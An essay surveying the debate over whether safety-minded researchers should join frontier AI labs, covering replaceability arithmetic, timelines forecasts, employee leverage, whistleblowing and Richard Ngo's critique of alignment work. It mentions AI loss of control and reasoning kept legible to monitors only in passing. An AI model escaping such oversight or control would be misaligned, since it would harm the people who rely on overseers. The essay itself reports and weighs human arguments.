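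Rogero, who works on communications at MIRI, posted *So You Want to Work at a Frontier AI Lab* in June 2025. When software engineers ask him whether to join one, he always says no. He argues that most safety work at labs "enables or excuses continued scaling" without addressing the hard problems of alignment. He supports many kinds of alignment research and expects some of it to advance capabilities very little or not at all, so he mainly objects to doing it at a lab. He recommends policy work, or research at organisations that aren't trying to build AGI.

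His critics accused him of "selectively applied fatalism". They thought he was too sure that labs would fail at alignment and that one person could not improve their chances. In the comments, this led to a disagreement about what successful alignment research will look like. One critic expected it to look much like ordinary deep learning, as RLHF did, which would make labs a good place to do it. An opponent found it odd to expect more of the work that had created the problems to solve them, but admitted to knowing more about corporate behaviour than the technical questions.

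### If someone else would take the job

Labs get many applicants, so perhaps the work will happen whoever takes the job. A commenter on Ellen's post argued that the person hired instead would be less skilled and less motivated towards safety, while the safety-washing would continue almost unchanged. The commenter thought this probably justified taking capabilities jobs too, because someone worried about safety would fill a position that would otherwise go to someone who wasn't.

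80,000 Hours doesn't find this very convincing. If a lab offers you a job, it probably expects you to do the work better than the next candidate, which is bad if the work is harmful. High salaries and fast hiring also suggest that labs are short of talent, so one more good applicant probably means more work gets done. JackM, a commenter on the review, replied that a safety-conscious engineer might build the same system more safely, cooperate more with the safety team or raise concerns with leadership. Ellen would rather see "less talented sketchy-looking people" join the labs.

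Replaceability reduces the good a person does as well as the harm. If the next candidate would do 90% as much safety research and cause 90% as much acceleration, the hire is responsible for only a tenth of each. A job that was harmful on balance is still harmful, though less so. The replaceability argument helps justify taking the job only if the hire differs from the replacement more in their safety work than in how much they speed up AI. That is plausible for a safety job, where motivation matters a lot, but less so for an engineer whose task is to make training faster.

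### A worked example

One of Rogero's critics supposed that the labs had a 20% chance of creating aligned superintelligence, meaning AI that is far more capable than people but still does what they intend. The critic thought that raising this to 20.01% would be an incredible achievement for one person. Another reader supposed that non-profit researchers, given enough time, had an 80% chance of solving the problem. The hire would then do net harm if their work shortened that time enough to cut the researchers' chance by 0.0025 percentage points.

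The reader didn't show any working, but a simple formula, reconstructed here, gives the same figure. Let L be the lab's chance of solving alignment and O the outsiders' chance. If either success is enough, and the two are independent, the chance that somebody solves it is

P = 1 − (1 − L)(1 − O)

With L at 20% and O at 80%, P is 84%. The hire adds 0.01 points to L, but this matters only in the 20% of cases where the outsiders fail, so P rises by 0.01 × 0.2 = 0.002 points. A drop in O matters only in the 80% of cases where the lab fails, so the hire breaks even if O falls by 0.002 ÷ 0.8 = 0.0025 points. If O is only 20%, the hire's contribution matters four times as often, and the break-even loss rises to 0.01 points.

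The lab's 20% makes little difference, since at 2% the threshold would still be about 0.002 points. But the formula assumes that labs would adopt a solution found by outsiders, and that no careless company builds superintelligence without one. It also treats the two efforts as independent, although a problem that proves easy for one group would probably be easy for the other. The lab would then tend to succeed when the outsiders did too, so the hire would probably add less.

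The most important assumption is that outsiders get enough time. If, for illustration, their chance of success rises steadily from zero to 80% over 20 years, they gain 4 percentage points a year, and we can convert the thresholds into hours. The last two columns show how much sooner AGI would arrive if one extra researcher sped up progress by one part in 6,000 or one part in 1,000.

| Time until AGI | Outsiders' chance | Speed-up at which the hire breaks even | Speed-up of 1 in 6,000 | Speed-up of 1 in 1,000 |
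|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 years | 80% | 5.5 hours | 29 hours | 175 hours |
| 5 years | 20% | 22 hours | 7 hours | 44 hours |
| 1 year | 4% | 26 hours | 1.5 hours | 9 hours |

At either rate, the hire does net harm if 20 years are left and net good if one year is left, since outsiders were unlikely to finish in one year anyway. These figures come from estimates about capabilities researchers, and a safety researcher would presumably speed up progress less.

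The table also assumes that the hire adds the same 0.01 points in one year as in 20. If the contribution shrinks in proportion to the time available, the hire does net harm in every row. So short timelines favour joining only if the hire can be useful quickly.

Recent forecasts are much closer to the bottom row. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Co-author Daniel Kokotajlo, who had disputed Ngo's advice on fit, previously had the earliest forecast of the group, with even odds of automated researchers before 2029. The main new evidence was an estimate by the evaluation group METR that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to. Lifland and colleagues attribute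 a speed-up of about 1.7 times to AI itself.

If the forecasters are right, an 80% chance for outsiders is far too high unless something slows the labs down. That weakens the case that a hire wastes the outsiders' time. But the lab's 20% is no more believable, because the forecasters also think companies are not on track to align such a system.

Their forecast assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown, but they urgently want one, ideally an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. On the illustrative figures, a slowdown that gave outsiders another five years would raise the outsiders' chance by 20 percentage points, 2,000 times as much as the hire raises the lab's chance. If a lab's reputation for safety makes politicians less willing to impose a slowdown, the harm could easily outweigh the benefit of the hire's research. Employees could do just as much good if they can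 get their lab to support a slowdown.

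## Whether employees can change a lab, and how Ngo's view changed

Ngo's 2023 essay gives little reason to expect that employees could get a lab to support a slowdown, since he was optimistic only about proposals that would take little away from the lab's capabilities work. An employee who wants a slowdown can propose it, try to get a say in the decision, or warn people outside the lab.

### Making proposals

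Some proposals do succeed. In the comments on *What just happened?* (Ngo, 2026), a retrospective on alignment researchers at the labs, someone who joined DeepMind's communications and policy staff in 2018 described changing a rule about how researchers discussed extinction risk. DeepMind had coached them to dismiss questions about it as alarmism from science fiction and to talk about health or climate instead. After staff lobbied intensively for months, DeepMind did less to discourage researchers from acknowledging the risk and let the safety team publish more. The commenter said the resistance had come from the middle layers of the organisation, not the top.

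This fits what Ngo wrote in 2023. The change delayed no product and used no computing power, and it still took months.

Employees who objected to capabilities work had less success. A researcher on OpenAI's reinforcement learning team remembers arguing against the safety case for WebGPT, a model that could browse the web. Its supporters thought a model that could look things up would be more honest. OpenAI built it anyway, and as Ngo understands it, ChatGPT inherited much of its code. Ngo also understands that Paul Christiano, who helped develop RLHF at OpenAI, opposed the company's push to build larger language models partly for the sake of safety research, but OpenAI went ahead and built them.

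These recollections come from people who lost, and a lab has little reason to publicise a project it dropped because employees objected. The public record therefore probably understates how often employees succeed.

Sam Marks, who leads Anthropic's scalable oversight team, gave a more favourable account in reply to *What just happened?*. He said he has found Anthropic's leaders generally reasonable and responsive to good arguments when safety staff ask for things. He added that if they had tricked him into thinking so, they would probably trick a newcomer too.

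But Marks doesn't think pressure from employees has contributed much to it. He thinks joining a lab for political leverage is a weak plan at present, partly because Anthropic already has many capabilities staff who care about safety. He also expects employees to lose influence quickly as AI does more of the research, presumably because a lab that needs fewer researchers loses less when they leave. He thinks better evidence about risks matters more than pressure. People can gather some of that evidence outside a lab, and his list of good places to work includes METR and the UK's AI Security Institute as well as labs' safety teams.

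### Taking part in decisions

People near the top of a lab can sometimes restrain it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said that the company had a usable chatbot before ChatGPT came out and didn't release it for fear of accelerating the AI race. Ngo gives Anthropic credit for this. He had also criticised Amodei for being unwilling to withhold an OpenAI paper on scaling laws, which describe how language models improve with more computing power and data. Readers replied that OpenAI had withheld the paper for about six months, and Ngo retracted the criticism.

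Even then, it is hard to say whether holding back helped. One reader thought that if Anthropic had released its chatbot first, Claude might have become the one most people use, and Anthropic would have more political influence today.

The clearest case of ordinary employees reversing a decision came in November 2023, after OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and he was back within days. Many employees owned shares that would have lost value if the company had fallen apart. The episode shows that employees have a lot of power when nearly all agree, but they used it against the board that was supposed to hold the company to its mission.

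Christiano now has more formal power over OpenAI than an employee would. In September 2026 he joined the board of its nonprofit, and he explained why in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board* (Christiano, 2026). He estimated the risk of a catastrophic loss of control over AI at 4% within a year and 15% within three years. He didn't think OpenAI or the rest of the industry was on track to make this risk acceptable, but he thought OpenAI could reduce it significantly.

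Christiano serves on the Safety and Security Committee. The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, describes it as a committee of the Foundation's board. Under an agreement with California's attorney general, the committee can halt a release even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit it. One reader of Christiano's statement objected that most of the danger comes from training a model and running it internally, before any release. The committee's independence is also uncertain, because nine people, including Altman, sat on both the nonprofit's board and the company's when Christiano joined.

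### Warning the public

An employee who can't persuade a lab internally can take the argument public. But much of the evidence is confidential, and outsiders often can't check a claim without it. A whistleblower also usually gets only one chance, because a lab is unlikely to keep sharing secrets with someone who has exposed one. If they speak early, they may not have enough evidence to persuade anyone, but if they wait for more, they may speak too late.

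OpenAI used to make this harder. It asked departing employees to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company, and those who refused or revealed the promise risked losing their shares. Christiano signed the standard agreement when he left in 2021. He first addressed this publicly when a reader asked in the comments on his statement, but he disagreed with the reader's source about what the agreement meant legally and in practice.

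When Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance at OpenAI, left in April 2024, he refused to sign an agreement limiting what he could say afterward, though he expected this to cost him most of his family's wealth. Vox reported on the agreements in May, and OpenAI then released former employees from them. His departure and the press coverage helped change OpenAI's policy on what former employees could say, but that policy didn't concern how the company built AI.

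The leaders of OpenAI's Superalignment team, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left the same month, and OpenAI disbanded the team. OpenAI had promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by mid-2023. Leike said the team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products". In October Miles Brundage, whom Ngo had worked under for three years, also left, and OpenAI disbanded his team.

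Ngo resigned from OpenAI in November 2024. In his farewell message he wrote that he still had unanswered questions about the previous year's events there, which made it harder to trust that his work would benefit the world in the long run. He had also found it harder than he expected to help AGI go well in a robust way. But he said no single reason had decided his resignation. Brundage's departure had made him look at other options, and he wanted to publish his work and get feedback, which is difficult when writing about sensitive topics inside a company.

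Ngo has since played down the role of principle in his resignation. In the comments on *What just happened?*, he said that he didn't deserve much credit for leaving, because the main catalyst was the end of Brundage's team. He could have stayed, but with much less freedom in his research.

These departures are weak evidence about whether insiders can change a lab. People who are getting their way have less reason to resign, and those who stay can rarely describe what they prevented. A resignation also doesn't show what the person would have achieved by staying.

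Departures can make information public, though. When the research engineer Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026 over fears that AI would get out of control, The Wall Street Journal covered it. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at the company, responded publicly that Coxon was right about how seriously its staff take the danger. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%, and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence.

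Some people think employees should refuse harmful work and make the lab fire them. The lab could instead move them to a job where they have no influence, then wait for a better excuse to fire them. It might also say it fired them for something else, which outsiders would find hard to check.

OpenAI's firing of three safety researchers shows how hard that can be. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, October 2026) reports that, according to OpenAI, an investigation found that Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni had broken its policies on handling sensitive information. The company called this a "breach of trust" and said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The three dispute its account and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with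 METR, the outside evaluator. He said talking to METR was his job.

Both sides could be partly right, since someone whose job is to brief an evaluator regularly handles sensitive information and could break a rule while doing that job. The three also wrote that they feared OpenAI's communication about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety. That could happen even if OpenAI's account is accurate, because colleagues who can't see the evidence may decide it is safer to say less.

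### Pressure on judgment

Labs also influence people who don't work for them. Akash, who had argued with Ngo about advocacy in 2023, wrote on LessWrong that many people entering AI safety hope to work at a lab and expect to lose that chance if they become known as critics. As a result, Akash argued, most of the strong criticism comes from people who have given up on such a job.

Ngo's account of his own behaviour suggests the pressure is at least as strong inside the labs. While writing *What just happened?*, he reread an early post by Adam Shimi on the community's reluctance to criticise AI companies and found that he had strongly downvoted it. He thinks he was scared that the alignment community would alienate OpenAI, and he was horrified by how "sycophantic" he had been. He says money, prestige or closeness to power was a large part of why he joined OpenAI.

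He also remembers Altman arguing, in 2022 or 2023, that faster progress on algorithms would make AI safer by reducing the hardware overhang. Ngo avoided considering that Altman might not mean it. Ngo changed his mind when he heard that Altman planned to raise enormous sums for new chip factories, which would increase the supply of hardware that Altman had presented as a danger.

Jan Kulveit, who works on alignment in Prague, gave a more general explanation in the comments. He thinks people's beliefs often shift until the well-paid option seems harmless or even helpful, and that this happens more often than people knowingly accepting money to do something they believe is dangerous. Intelligent people, in his view, just find better justifications. If so, promising to leave a lab when the work becomes harmful isn't enough, because the job may change what the employee counts as harmful.

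### What Ngo now argues

In *What just happened?*, Ngo mainly argues that alignment researchers did so much to advance AI that the distinction between alignment and capabilities research has lost most of its meaning. He is less enthusiastic about scalable oversight, which was one of his favourite research directions in 2023. He now expects that most work on hard-to-check tasks will produce training data for current models but won't be able to oversee much more capable ones. He still finds the concepts behind his 2023 test useful in some ways, but can't see how to make them rigorous enough to predict anything about superintelligence.

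Ngo describes researchers at OpenAI who justified RLHF as a first step towards better oversight, while Amodei justified larger models partly as a way to do better safety research. Geoffrey Irving then moved from OpenAI to DeepMind, where he argued for language models. Ngo quotes Sebastian Mallaby, who writes in *The Infinity Machine* that Irving's arrival tipped the balance towards language models. Irving helped start DeepMind's first large language model in 2020 and later led work on Sparrow, a chatbot trained with RLHF.

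Some DeepMind researchers argued that language models were a safer path to AGI than reinforcement learning. Ngo objects that people who feared reinforcement learning shouldn't have pioneered a way to apply it to language models. He thinks this is significant evidence that the argument was insincere. The evidence is weaker than he suggests, since someone could think that a little reinforcement learning on top of a language model is much safer than training an agent with reinforcement learning from the start.

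Anthropic's first paper described building a general language assistant as tackling alignment "directly". Ngo finds this absurd, because the company was creating the predecessor to Claude to have something to align. He also worries about Anthropic's plan to automate alignment research, since a model good at alignment research will also be good at capabilities research.

Christiano thinks ChatGPT would have had a very similar effect if OpenAI had trained it only on examples of good conversations, without RLHF. Ngo answers with OpenAI's finding that people preferred the outputs of a small model trained with RLHF to those of a model more than 100 times its size. But OpenAI had trained the small model on the judgments of people similar to those who compared the outputs. Ngo first said this didn't change his point much, then conceded in the comments that correcting for it could shrink the small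 model's advantage a lot.

Ngo is confident that people who tend to bring about the opposite of their stated goals can't be trusted with great power, and neither can a community that doesn't hold them accountable. The alignment community had said it would advance alignment faster than capabilities, and in his view it mostly did the reverse. He does not claim to know that speeding up AI was bad for the world. He says that would take large-scale reasoning about consequences that he can't do reliably.

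Elsewhere in the series, he lists mistakes he thinks the community is still making. One is trusting Anthropic too much, as it once trusted OpenAI. Another is trying to convince the US government to take AGI much more seriously. Calling this a mistake goes further than his 2023 worries about advocacy.

Ngo proposes that people decide as if they were choosing for many others as well as themselves. Someone who did this, he writes, "would be much less likely to join (or stay at) unethical organizations" with the aim of limiting the harm those organizations do. He doesn't tell everyone to avoid lab jobs. He lets individuals judge how to apply the rule, but recommends erring on the side of applying it too much.

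Chatbots illustrate the reason for the rule. Suppose three labs could each release one within a few months of the others. If only one lab holds back, the public waits a few months at most, so researchers at each lab can tell themselves their work makes almost no difference. But the delay might be years if all three hold back. Ngo points out that people worried about safety were deeply involved in all three ChatGPT-like systems that labs developed in 2022, so the person who would have done the work anyway was often another safety researcher.

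Ngo's own career hasn't made him more positive about lab jobs. He thinks almost all the value of his and Kokotajlo's time at OpenAI came from learning to deal with people who weren't acting in good faith. Neither had planned to learn this, and he believes most alignment researchers there got worse at it.

Ngo seems to object even to a seat on the board. The most prominent reply to Christiano's statement, which appears to be Ngo's, says that the writer and Christiano both behaved in "low-integrity ways" because of their affiliation with OpenAI. The writer resigned from Constellation, an AI safety research centre, and thinks Christiano is the biggest influence on its strategy. Another reader saw nothing wrong with some thoughtful people giving up their public voice to reason with powerful institutions while others stay independent. That division of labour works only if the people inside still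 notice when they are failing, and Ngo doubts that they do.

### Replies to Ngo

Marks recognised himself in *What just happened?*. He said he would have made the same choices as Christiano and should change what he does if those choices made things worse, but he wasn't convinced they had. Current models could cause a lot of havoc and mostly don't, and they write out much of their reasoning in words that people can monitor. He thought earlier alignment work probably deserved some of the credit, and that Ngo had assumed its benefits were close to zero.

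Ngo agreed that many things had gone better than expected but attributed most of this to luck. He said he couldn't evaluate what would have happened otherwise, and didn't think others could either. That makes his position hard to refute, but it also means he can't show that Marks's work does harm.

Another commenter objected that the people Ngo criticises had mostly accepted that speeding up AI was a downside but thought other benefits outweighed it, so he would need to weigh the two to show they were wrong. Ngo replied that he was criticising how they reasoned. He wants people to treat arguments that depend on what would have happened otherwise, which can't be known, as rationalisation by default, unless the person making them has shown integrity, for example by being willing to expose their employer. The commenter thought this norm was so strict that it would rule out too many good plans.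 It would also count against someone who stays quiet at a lab for honest reasons.

One defender of lab jobs thought that alignment depends heavily on how careful the people building AI are, and that nobody is likely to stop them. On those assumptions, Ngo's rule can support the opposite conclusion, because if everyone who fears AI follows the rule and leaves, only people who don't fear it will be left to build it.

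Kulveit objected that the rule calls for sacrifices that nobody rewards. In early 2023 his group had ideas for making language models more capable and chose not to publish them. It got almost no credit for this and had trouble keeping staff and raising money. He suggested that a wiser Kokotajlo who had never joined OpenAI would have struggled to get noticed at all. Ngo accepted that his own prestige and money from OpenAI should make people more sceptical of his advice, but he would rather have a small community that honours such sacrifices than a large one that doesn't.

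In a longer reply, one reader questioned whether the alignment community ever had the power that Ngo thinks it misused, and suggested working out how many sympathetic employees it would take to win a dispute inside a lab. If it takes half the staff and only 5% are sympathetic, those employees should focus on persuading colleagues. If close to half are sympathetic, they could sign a pledge that takes effect only once enough others have signed, so that nobody has to take the risk alone.

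The letter that brought Altman back in 2023 suggests that collective threats can work when almost everyone agrees. Getting that many signatures would be much harder for a slowdown that could reduce the value of employees' shares. Even a successful pledge would bind only one lab, and the writer doubted that companies such as xAI would follow.
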